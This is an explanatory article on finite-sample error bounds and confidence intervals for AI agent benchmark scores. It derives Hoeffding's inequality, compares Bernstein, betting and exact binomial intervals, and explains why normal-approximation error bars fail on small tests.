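# Finite-sample error bounds for AI agent benchmark scores, and how much testing high-stakes decisions need

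## What a benchmark score estimates

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal, then runs the commands the model writes and returns the results until the model finishes or the attempt reaches a limit on time or cost. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the outcome. The main score is usually an average over a limited number of attempts, such as "70% of tasks solved", but the people who rely on it generally want to know how the agent would do over far more attempts. Finite-sample error bounds are theorems that limit how far the observed average can be from the true average for a given number of attempts, if certain assumptions hold.

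### Tasks, runs and scores

Evaluators test a model together with its surrounding software, known as the scaffold or harness. The scaffold can change the score substantially. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the agent has to resolve an issue from a real software project, and automated tests check the repair. One model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. A score therefore describes the combination of model and scaffold, and a change to either calls for a new test.

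Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at a task. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt, preferably by its outcome. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Under 0/1 scoring, a run earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, as on SWE-bench Verified. Under graded scoring, a run can earn partial credit. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, awards points for separate checks, up to 28 in one task. Both kinds of score can be put on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error bounds depend on that limited range. If a rare run could earn a million points, a few hundred runs without one would reveal very little about the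 average.

In *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, Chojecki (2025) calls a fully specified test a battery. The specification includes a finite set of tasks, their division into families, a rule that scores each run between 0 and 1, and a rule for drawing the random seeds (the numbers that start off a program's random choices). Suppose a battery has m = 50 tasks in five families of ten, and an agent runs each task r = 5 times, giving n = 250 results with a mean of 0.70. If each run scores either 0 or 1, the agent succeeded on 175 runs and failed on 75.

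### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which in theory makes every run identical.

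In practice, a model can respond differently to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding and batching. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can affect that order. Other users' traffic can therefore shift the computed probabilities slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Agents also face variation from outside the model, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, timeouts and retry rules among the sources.

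Such small differences can decide whether a run succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a widely used web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code more generally. In the first run, the model went straight to one file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

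Much of this variation averages out across a benchmark of 500 tasks, but not all. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of twelve configurations, and the gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench*, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third, while another scored 0.10 on all three.

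### Three target quantities

Each task i has its own true average, μᵢ, which is the mean score the agent would reach over endless runs of that task under the same conditions. The score of any single run is μᵢ plus a random part. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) splits scores the same way for ordinary question-and-answer tests. Nobody can observe μᵢ directly. A target quantity is a true average, like μᵢ, that a score is meant to estimate, and readers could take a reported 0.70 as an estimate of at least three of them.

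The most modest is the battery average, the mean of μᵢ over the 50 tasks in the test:

μ_battery = (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₅₀) / 50

Evaluators estimate the battery average by replacing each unknown μᵢ with the average of the five observed runs on that task. Statisticians call the result, here 0.70, a plug-in estimate because it plugs observed averages into a formula written for true ones. If the graders work properly and the runs are representative, the mean of this estimate over many repetitions of the test equals the battery average. This holds for simple and weighted averages, but not necessarily for more complicated formulas.

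Often, however, the 50 tasks are only examples. A company buying a coding agent wants to know how it performs across the task population, the larger collection from which the tested tasks are regarded as drawn. The quantity to estimate is then the population average, the mean of μᵢ over that whole collection. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, calls the average over the tested tasks "benchmark accuracy" and the population average "generalized accuracy", and warns that evaluators often report one figure without making clear which they mean. The choice can change a conclusion. When NIST compared language models on a set of science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the latter carries extra uncertainty from which questions happened to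 be in the test.

Much of the statistical literature treats a benchmark score as an estimate of average success over a population of tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) defines accuracy over a probability distribution of inputs, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a larger, unseen collection. A score estimates the population average only if the builders of the battery chose tasks that are a fair sample of a population somebody can describe. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. That is a sensible way to find faults, but it over-represents requests that have already caused trouble, so a score of 0.70 on such a battery would probably understate the agent's success on everyday requests.

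Two imaginary agents illustrate the difference. One always solves 35 of the 50 tasks and never solves the other 15. The other has a 70% chance on every task. Both have a battery average of 0.70. Repeating the test on the first agent would give exactly 0.70 every time, but it would not show how the agent fares on a 51st task, because a different choice of 50 tasks might have included 30 or 40 that it can solve. For a user who needs the same task done correctly five times in a row, the first agent would succeed on 70% of the tasks and the second on about 17% (0.7⁵). Real agents appear to lie between these extremes. In one of the scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of single runs, and they estimated that it would solve 15.5% of the tasks in all five of five attempts. If its chance of success were the same on every task, the second figure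 would be about 0.5%.

High-stakes decisions often depend on the failure rate p, the agent's true probability per run of a specified harmful or unacceptable outcome in actual use. An evaluator can't estimate p from the score of 0.70 alone, partly because a lost point and a harmful outcome are different events. The agent may have stopped and asked for help in all 75 unsuccessful runs, or it may have deleted a customer's records in ten of them. Some of the 175 successful runs may also have caused damage that no grader looked for. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. To estimate p, an evaluator must define the harmful outcome and then check every run for it.

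Even a careful count of harmful outcomes on the battery would describe only the battery's tasks and conditions. Users bring other requests, other data and sometimes hostile intentions. Princeton researchers commenting on draft NIST guidance cite a growing body of field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark performance and their results in deployment. They call their own findings, from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, preliminary. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists treating average accuracy as fitness for high-stakes use among the common pitfalls of evaluation. Estimating p in actual use from a test requires evidence that the test resembles that use, which no formula applied to the 250 results can supply.

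### Sampling error, bias and independence

Suppose the true battery average is 0.66. The observed 0.70 is then 0.04 too high because, by chance, the agent succeeded in more of the 250 runs than it would on average. This sampling error can go in either direction and tends to shrink as the number of runs grows. When the score is used to estimate the population average, the random choice of the 50 tasks adds a further sampling error, which can be reduced only by testing more tasks.

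Bias is error that remains however many runs are added. Anthropic describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, that asked for a script without saying where to save it. The automated tests looked for the file in one particular place, so an agent could do the work correctly and still fail. Suppose faults like this make every run of five of the 50 tasks score 0, and the agent would otherwise succeed 70% of the time on every task. The expected score falls from 0.70 to 0.63, and a thousand runs per task would only estimate 0.63 more precisely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) now reads the records of its test runs, partly because such bugs can hide what an agent is able to do.

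Whether an error counts as bias can depend on the quantity being estimated. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* attributes part of the scores on public benchmarks to memorization of the questions and answers. An agent that has memorized the solutions to ten of the 50 tasks does solve those ten, so its score is a fair estimate of the battery average but too high an estimate of the average over new tasks.

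The bounds also require the runs to be independent, which means that once the true averages are known, the result of one run doesn't help predict another. When the target is the battery average, five runs of the same task are nearly independent if each has a new seed and a clean environment. They are not if files left over from one run help the next, or if a server failure spoils an afternoon's runs. The runs are further from independent when the target is the population average, because all five share the difficulty of their task. The 250 results therefore carry less information than 250 runs on 250 different tasks would.

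### What a 95% bound guarantees

An error bound combines two numbers. The half-width, ε, is the largest distance between estimate and truth that the bound allows. The error probability, δ, is the chance that the actual distance turns out larger. With X̄ for the observed average and μ for the target quantity, the statement reads

Pr(|X̄ − μ| > ε) ≤ δ.

A 95% bound has δ = 0.05. For 250 independent results, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest theorems of this kind, gives a half-width of 0.086, so the interval around the observed score runs from about 0.61 to 0.79. For a 99% bound (δ = 0.01), the half-width grows to 0.103. These figures apply to the battery average and assume independent runs and no bias.

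The 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. Imagine that 1,000 teams each repeat the entire test with 250 fresh runs and draw an interval of 0.086 on either side of their own score. The scores and intervals will vary, but the battery average is fixed. On average, at least 950 of the 1,000 intervals will contain the battery average. Statisticians call this share the coverage.

The 95% describes how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true value, not the probability that the battery average lies between 0.61 and 0.79. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". They illustrate it with a deliberately useless procedure that takes two measurements and reports an interval containing all numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise.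 Before the measurements, the procedure has a 50% chance of producing an interval that contains the truth. Afterwards, it is clear whether the interval contains the truth, so the 50% no longer applies to it. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory in the 1930s, asked whether the stated probability applies to an interval already computed and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative".

Suppose an earlier test of the same agent on the same 50 tasks, with 10,000 runs, gave an average of 0.55. A reader who knew this would think it very unlikely that the true score lies between 0.61 and 0.79, even though the procedure that produced the new interval still has the same coverage. To give the probability that this particular interval contains the true score, an evaluator has to state how plausible each possible score was before the test (a prior distribution) and combine that with the data.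 Two evaluators with different priors can reach different probabilities from the same 250 results.

The interval also does not predict the next score. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) write in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that when two equally precise studies give normally distributed estimates, the 95% interval from one contains the other's estimate only 83% of the time, because both estimates are subject to chance. They also describe confidence intervals as a best-case measure of uncertainty, since an interval has its stated coverage only if every assumption behind it is true.

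Morey and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using confidence intervals to reason about data they already have. This objection has less force for planning a test, because an evaluator deciding how many runs to pay for has no results yet and needs a guarantee about how the procedure will perform. Neyman similarly saw the use of intervals as a rule for how to act. Where the assumptions hold, someone who always acts as if the target quantity lies inside the 95% interval will be wrong in no more than about 5% of cases over the long run.

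## How concentration inequalities bound the error of an average

The half-width of 0.086 for 250 results comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Statisticians call error bounds of this kind concentration inequalities. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), his bounds went unimproved until 1995. The proof has four short steps, which show where each assumption is used.

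### Deriving Hoeffding's inequality

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the results, each between 0 and 1, and let μᵢ now stand for the expected value of Xᵢ. X̄ is the observed average and μ is the average of the expected values. The steps below bound the probability that X̄ exceeds μ by ε or more, following Lugosi's (2004) lecture notes, *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*.

The starting point is Markov's inequality. If a quantity Y is never negative and has expected value E[Y], then Pr(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a. For example, if households in a town own one bicycle on average, at most a tenth of them can own ten or more. Write S for the total error, the sum of all the differences Xᵢ − μᵢ. The average is too high by at least ε exactly when S ≥ nε, and for any positive number s this happens exactly when e^(sS) ≥ e^(snε). Markov's inequality then gives

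Pr(S ≥ nε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(sS)].

The purpose of the exponential is to give large errors very heavy weight. Squaring the error instead leads to Chebyshev's inequality, which is much weaker. For 250 results, Chebyshev's inequality gives a 95% half-width of 14.1 percentage points, compared with 8.6 from Hoeffding's. The probability of an error of 20 points or more is at most 2.5% by Chebyshev's inequality and at most about four in a billion by Hoeffding's.

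The second step uses the independence of the results. The quantity e^(sS) is a product of n factors, one for each result, so its expected value is the product of the factors' expected values. It is therefore enough to bound each of those expected values separately.

Hoeffding's lemma supplies that bound. For any result between 0 and 1,

E[e^(s(Xᵢ − μᵢ))] ≤ e^(s²/8).

The proof starts from the fact that the exponential curve bends upward, so between 0 and 1 it never rises above the straight line joining its two ends. Replacing the curve with the line therefore cannot lower the expected value. The new expected value is the same as for a result that is always 0 or 1 and has the same mean, so 0/1 scoring is the worst case. For a 0/1 result, the logarithm of the left-hand side and its slope are both zero at s = 0. Its second derivative always has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1, so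 it never exceeds 1/4. The logarithm therefore cannot rise above s²/8.

Multiplying the n factors together gives

Pr(X̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε + ns²/8).

This is true for every positive s, so the last step is to choose the s that makes the right-hand side smallest. The exponent is a parabola in s with its lowest point at s = 4ε, where it equals −2nε². The same argument covers averages that are too low, and adding the two probabilities gives Hoeffding's inequality:

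Pr(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With n = 250 and ε = 0.086, the right-hand side is just under 0.05.

The proof used the results' limited range in the lemma and their independence in the product. It did not require the results to have the same expected value or distribution, so the inequality applies to benchmarks, whose tasks differ in difficulty. An agent might succeed 95% of the time on one task and 20% on another, and the inequality would still bound the distance between its score and the battery average.

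If scores run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the half-width is ten times as large in the units of the score. A lack of independence is harder to notice. Suppose a fault in the harness copies the result of each task's first run into its other four runs. The file still holds 250 entries, but only 50 are independent, so the half-width is 19.2 points.

Hoeffding also showed that his bounds hold for a random sample drawn without replacement from a finite pool. An evaluator could therefore pick 250 tasks at random from a pool of 2,000, run each once, and apply the half-width of 8.6 points to the estimate of the agent's average over the whole pool.

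### Half-width and number of tests

Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to the error probability δ and solving for ε or for n gives the two formulas that evaluators need:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95% bound, ln(2/δ) = ln 40, or about 3.69. The table gives half-widths in percentage points.

| Independent results (n) | Half-width at 95% | Half-width at 99% |
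|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2 | 23.0 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| 185 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 250 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| 738 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 18,445 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Halving the half-width takes four times as many results, because ε is squared in the formula for n. This is because independent errors partly cancel. The variance of a sum of independent results is the sum of their variances, so four times as many results typically make the total error only twice as large. Dividing that total by four times as many results halves the average error. Going from 250 results to 1,000 reduces the half-width from 8.6 points to 4.3, and reaching 2.1 takes 4,000. At $2 per run, a half-width of five points costs about $1,500 and a half-width of one point about $37,000.

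Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional results than increasing precision, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. At the same half-width, 99% confidence takes 44% more results than 95%, and 99.9% takes about twice as many as 95%.

Neither formula depends on the agent's score or anything else measured in the test, so an evaluator can calculate the error bound before running any tests. For 250 independent runs, the plan can state that the error will be at most 8.6 points, with 95% confidence, whether the agent is strong or weak.

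If the only question is whether the agent's true average could be much lower than its score, a one-sided bound is enough, and it replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). With 250 results, the 95% margin falls to 7.7 points, so a score of 0.70 implies with 95% confidence that the battery average is at least 0.62.

### Formulas other than the average

Benchmarks also report figures that are not simple averages, such as the share of tasks an agent solves in most of its attempts. McDiarmid's inequality covers any formula f that no single result can change by much. Suppose that changing result i, with all the others fixed, can change the value of f by at most cᵢ. If the results are independent, then

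Pr(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* states the bound for each direction separately, and adding the two gives this two-sided version. The proof tracks how the expected final value of f changes as the results are revealed one by one. The i-th result can move that expectation only within a range of width cᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to each change.

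Changing one of n results between 0 and 1 changes their average by at most 1/n. The squares of these n maximum changes sum to n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality gives the bound 2e^(−2nt²), the same as Hoeffding's.

The width of the error bound can depend heavily on what the evaluator counts as one result. For example, the score might be the share of the 50 tasks that the agent solves in at least three of its five runs. Changing one run affects at most one task, so it changes the share by at most 1/50. If the evaluator counts all 250 runs separately, the sum of the squared maximum changes is 250/2,500 = 0.1 and the 95% half-width is 43 points, which is almost useless. But changing all five runs of a task together still changes the share by at most 1/50. If the evaluator counts each task's five runs as one result, the sum falls to 50/2,500 = 0.02 and the half-width to 19.2 points.

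McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far f is likely to be from its expected value, which may differ from the target quantity. Suppose an agent's true average is 0.70 in each of five families, and an evaluator reports the highest of the five observed averages. At least one observed average will usually exceed 0.70 by chance, so the reported score will too. The inequality bounds how much this maximum varies but doesn't correct its upward bias, which must be handled separately when composite scores use such formulas.

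### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that results between 0 and 1 can have, 1/4, which occurs when an agent succeeds on exactly half of its runs. If the true variance is much smaller, the half-width is larger than it needs to be. Bernstein's inequality puts the variance into the bound. For results between 0 and 1 whose variances average σ²,

Pr(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−nε² / (2σ² + 2ε/3)).

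The closely related inequality of Bennett gives a slightly tighter half-width. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, write it in one-sided form, and the two-sided version is

ε = √(2σ² ln(2/δ) / n) + ln(2/δ) / (3n).

The first term is Hoeffding's half-width multiplied by 2σ, twice the standard deviation. The second is a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the variance is zero, only the correction remains, so doubling the number of results halves the bound.

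An evaluator seldom knows σ². Maurer and Pontil replaced it with the sample variance V, which the evaluator calculates from the results themselves. Their empirical Bernstein bound is also one-sided. Applying it in both directions, with half the error probability for each, gives

ε = √(2V ln(4/δ) / n) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The correction term is about eight times as large when the variance is unknown. The next table compares 95% half-widths, in percentage points, for agents with a mean score of 0.70. In the graded examples, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the variance is 0.01 instead of 0.21.

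| Results and scoring | Hoeffding | Bernstein–Bennett, variance known | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 0/1 scores | 8.6 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| 250, graded scores | 8.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 10,000, 0/1 scores | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000, graded scores | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For the running example, with 0/1 scores and 250 results, the empirical Bernstein bound is wider than Hoeffding's. At this success rate, it would take nearly 50 million results for the empirical Bernstein bound to become tighter. With 250 results, it is tighter only if the standard deviation of the scores is below about 0.24. With 50 results, its correction term alone is 20.9 points, which exceeds Hoeffding's half-width. The empirical Bernstein bound does better on large tests with consistent graded scores. In the last row of the table, Hoeffding's inequality would need about 116,000 results to match what the empirical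 Bernstein bound achieves with 10,000.

For 0/1 scores near 0 or 1 there is a better option that requires no separate estimate of the variance. It goes back to the proof of Hoeffding's lemma and keeps the exact expression for a 0/1 result instead of replacing q(1 − q) with 1/4. As given by Kakade, in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, the result is

Pr(X̄ ≥ μ + ε) ≤ e^(−n·KL(μ + ε‖μ)),

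with KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), a measure of how far apart two success rates are. The interval consists of every μ for which KL(X̄‖μ) is at most ln(2/δ)/n. For a score of 0.70 on 250 runs, it extends from 0.618 to 0.774, slightly narrower than Hoeffding's 0.614 to 0.786. For a score of 0.98 it extends from 0.946 to 0.996, whereas Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower end at 0.894. Exact binomial intervals, which use the full probability distribution of the number of successes, can be narrower still when all runs have the same chance of success.

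When a battery mixes easy and hard tasks, the sample variance can be much larger than the σ² in Bernstein's inequality, which measures only how much each result varies around its own expected value. For an agent that always solves 35 of the 50 tasks and never solves the other 15, σ² is zero, and the Bernstein–Bennett half-width for the battery average would be half a point. The sample variance of its 250 results is 0.21, because the tasks differ from one another. Maurer and Pontil proved that their bound remains valid in this case, since the sample variance is on average at least as large as σ², but the bound is much wider than necessary.

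Comparing repeated results on the same task can recover some of that precision. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyzes a scheme in which the evaluator sees one result for each of M tasks and a second result for a random subset of t tasks. From disagreements within the pairs, the evaluator calculates an upper limit on how much results vary within tasks and uses it in Bernstein's inequality. If repeated results never disagree, the width of the interval is of order 1/√(Mt) + 1/M, compared with 1/√M from Hoeffding's inequality without the second results.

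### Intervals from betting

A newer approach treats each possible value of the average as a claim to bet against. In the version in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), the evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money for each candidate value m. Before each result Xᵢ, she chooses a stake λᵢ using only the earlier results, and the result multiplies her money by 1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − m). If m is the true average, no strategy has a positive expected profit, so by Markov's inequality the probability that she finishes with 20 units or more is at most 1/20. The 95% interval consists of all the values of m against which she finishes with less than 20 units. Suppose she bets against m = 0.5 with a constant stake of 0.8. Each success multiplies her money by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6. After 175 successes and 75 failures she has more than 800 million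 units, so 0.5 is not in the interval.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the starting money between bets that the average is above m and bets that it is below, and adjust the stakes to the variance seen so far. They also show that the proof of Hoeffding's inequality amounts to a betting game with the odds against the player, and that fair odds avoid the resulting loss. In their simulations, the betting intervals were narrower than both Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals, especially for lopsided scores with low variance.

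Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the method requires each new result to have the same expected value, whatever the earlier results were. Running a battery's tasks in a fixed order violates this requirement if the tasks differ in difficulty. An evaluator can meet it by choosing the task for each run at random, since every run's expected score is then the battery average.

With very large samples, even the Bernstein–Bennett interval with a known variance is 39% wider than the usual normal approximation at 95% confidence, so it needs about 1.9 times as many tests to reach the same precision. But the normal approximation doesn't guarantee its coverage at a finite sample size. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) gives a betting interval that has this guarantee and approaches the width of the normal approximation as independent,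 identically distributed results accumulate.

Norbert Gaffke proposed a rival method in 2005, a test whose validity remained a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting interval was the shortest in all their simulations. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas report that their interval is competitive with Gaffke's, and that a version using extra random numbers is narrower. Gaffke's method requires independent results, while the betting interval allows dependence that leaves the expected value of the next result unchanged. For 0/1 scores, Gaffke's interval is the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact binomial interval from 1934, so Gaffke's method improves on it only when scores are graded.

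## Exact and approximate intervals for small tests

A 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality has at least 95% coverage for any number of results, provided its assumptions hold. Most error bars on benchmark scores lack this guarantee because evaluators usually calculate them from an approximation. Its coverage approaches 95% as the number of results grows, but can fall far short of that on a small test. The approximate intervals are narrower than Hoeffding's and are accurate on large tests, but how well they perform on small ones is disputed.

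### The normal approximation

By the central limit theorem, the average of a large number of independent results roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Miller recommends using this fact to put error bars on language model scores. The evaluator first calculates the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one repetition of the test to the next. For 0/1 scores with an observed average of X̄, it is

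SE = √(X̄(1 − X̄) / n),

and the 95% interval is X̄ ± 1.96 × SE. For 175 successes in 250 independent results with the same chance of success, the standard error is 0.029 and the interval runs from 0.643 to 0.757. The half-width is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 8.6 from Hoeffding's inequality.

For graded scores, the sample variance replaces X̄(1 − X̄). Miller notes that Meta used the 0/1 formula for fractional scores too in its Llama 3 report, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

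Miller also advises evaluators to use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, and to reduce noise by sampling several answers per question or using the model's token probabilities. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise because it changes the model's behavior. For comparing two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question, because models tend to do poorly on the same questions. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Finally, Miller recommends calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs. In a made-up but realistic case, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

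### How the approximation fails on small tests

Many benchmarks are much smaller than that. MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, has 75 tasks, and a round of the AIME mathematics contest has 15 questions. Expert-written material is expensive. The 510 labeled contracts in CUAD, a legal benchmark, cost an estimated $2 million. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

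In their main experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true value. At 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and these intervals did worse on smaller datasets.

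The formula fails mainly because it estimates the standard error from the observed score. When a score is close to 1 by chance, the estimated error is too small. Suppose an agent succeeds 98% of the time and attempts 15 tasks. It has a 74% chance of a perfect score, in which case the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 1, not the true rate of 0.98. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 26% of the time.

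Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar simulation with twelve success rates from 2% to 98%. The normal interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 results and 91% with 100. Those averages are low partly because seven of the twelve rates are within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. Arawjo also drew small samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value. Coverage was then 85% with 15 results and 95% with 100, so the normal approximation can be adequate for real scores at a sample size where Bowyer and colleagues found it inadequate.

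Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval usually works when its assumptions hold, but they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the case. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse on large tests and much better on small ones. This argument is persuasive for 0/1 scores, since standard software already includes these alternatives.

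They also give a real example, a 20-question test from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The agent must spell out strings using 26 tools, each of which types one letter. For some models the normal interval had zero width, and for others it extended beyond the possible range of scores. An agent with 19 successes in 20, for instance, would get an interval from 0.85 to 1.05.

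### One perfect score under six methods

The table gives 95% intervals for the running example, again treating all 250 results as equally likely to be successes, and for an agent that succeeds on 20 out of 20 tasks.

| Method | 175 of 250 | 20 of 20 | Coverage of at least 95% at every sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 to 0.76 | 1.00 to 1.00 | No |
| Bootstrap | 0.64 to 0.76 | 1.00 to 1.00 | No |
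| Wilson | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.84 to 1.00 | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.84 to 1.00 | No |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.83 to 1.00 | Yes, if all results have the same chance of success |
| Hoeffding | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.70 to 1.00 | Yes |

The first five methods agree to within about a percentage point for a score of 0.70 on 250 results, but the choice of method matters a great deal for a perfect score on 20 tasks.

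To compute a bootstrap interval, the evaluator draws n results at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. She repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the averages. If all 20 results are successes, every draw is also 20 successes, so the interval has zero width, like the normal interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages on large tests. On small tests, it doesn't fix the normal interval's problems. In Arawjo's simulation, the two had almost the same coverage for 0/1 scores.

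Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, also uses the normal distribution, but in a different way. For each candidate success rate θ, the evaluator calculates the standard error that the score would have if θ were the truth, and keeps θ if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(X̄ + z²/(2n) ± z√(X̄(1 − X̄)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

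The center of the interval is the score the agent would have after about two extra successes and two extra failures. For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 20/23.84 = 0.839 when n = 20. The interval still has a width above zero because the standard error is calculated from each candidate success rate, such as 0.9, rather than from the agent's score.

The Bayesian method here starts from a uniform prior, which treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After S successes and F failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), and the evaluator cuts off 2.5% of it at each end. After 20 successes and no failures, the probability that the true rate lies below θ is θ²¹. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.839, which matches Wilson's limit to three decimal places by coincidence at this sample size.

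The exact binomial interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes a low success rate θ if an agent with that rate would do at least as well as observed less than 2.5% of the time. The chance of 20 successes in a row is θ²⁰, which equals 0.025 when θ is 0.832, so the lower limit is 0.832. The Bayesian limit differs slightly because the uniform prior in effect adds one success, raising the exponent from 20 to 21. If the 20 tasks differ in difficulty, a perfect score is even less likely for the same average success rate, so any average below 0.832 would still produce this result less than 2.5% of the time.

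Hoeffding's limit of 0.696 is much lower because his inequality always allows for the largest possible variance. An agent with a true success rate of 0.696 would score 20 out of 20 in fewer than one in a thousand tests, but the inequality only shows that the probability is at most 2.5%. The KL-based bound keeps the exact expression for 0/1 outcomes in its proof. It leads to the same equation, θ²⁰ = 0.025, and so to exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit, which means that Hoeffding's simplification accounts for the whole gap between 0.70 and 0.83.

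### Choosing among the better methods

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, whose coverage was close to nominal at all four sizes. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. These cover the true value more than 95% of the time because successes come in whole numbers, so the probability cut off at each end usually has to be less than 2.5%.

The simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. This match guarantees that Bayesian intervals have exactly their nominal coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with accuracies concentrated around particular values, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small datasets, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the datasets grew.

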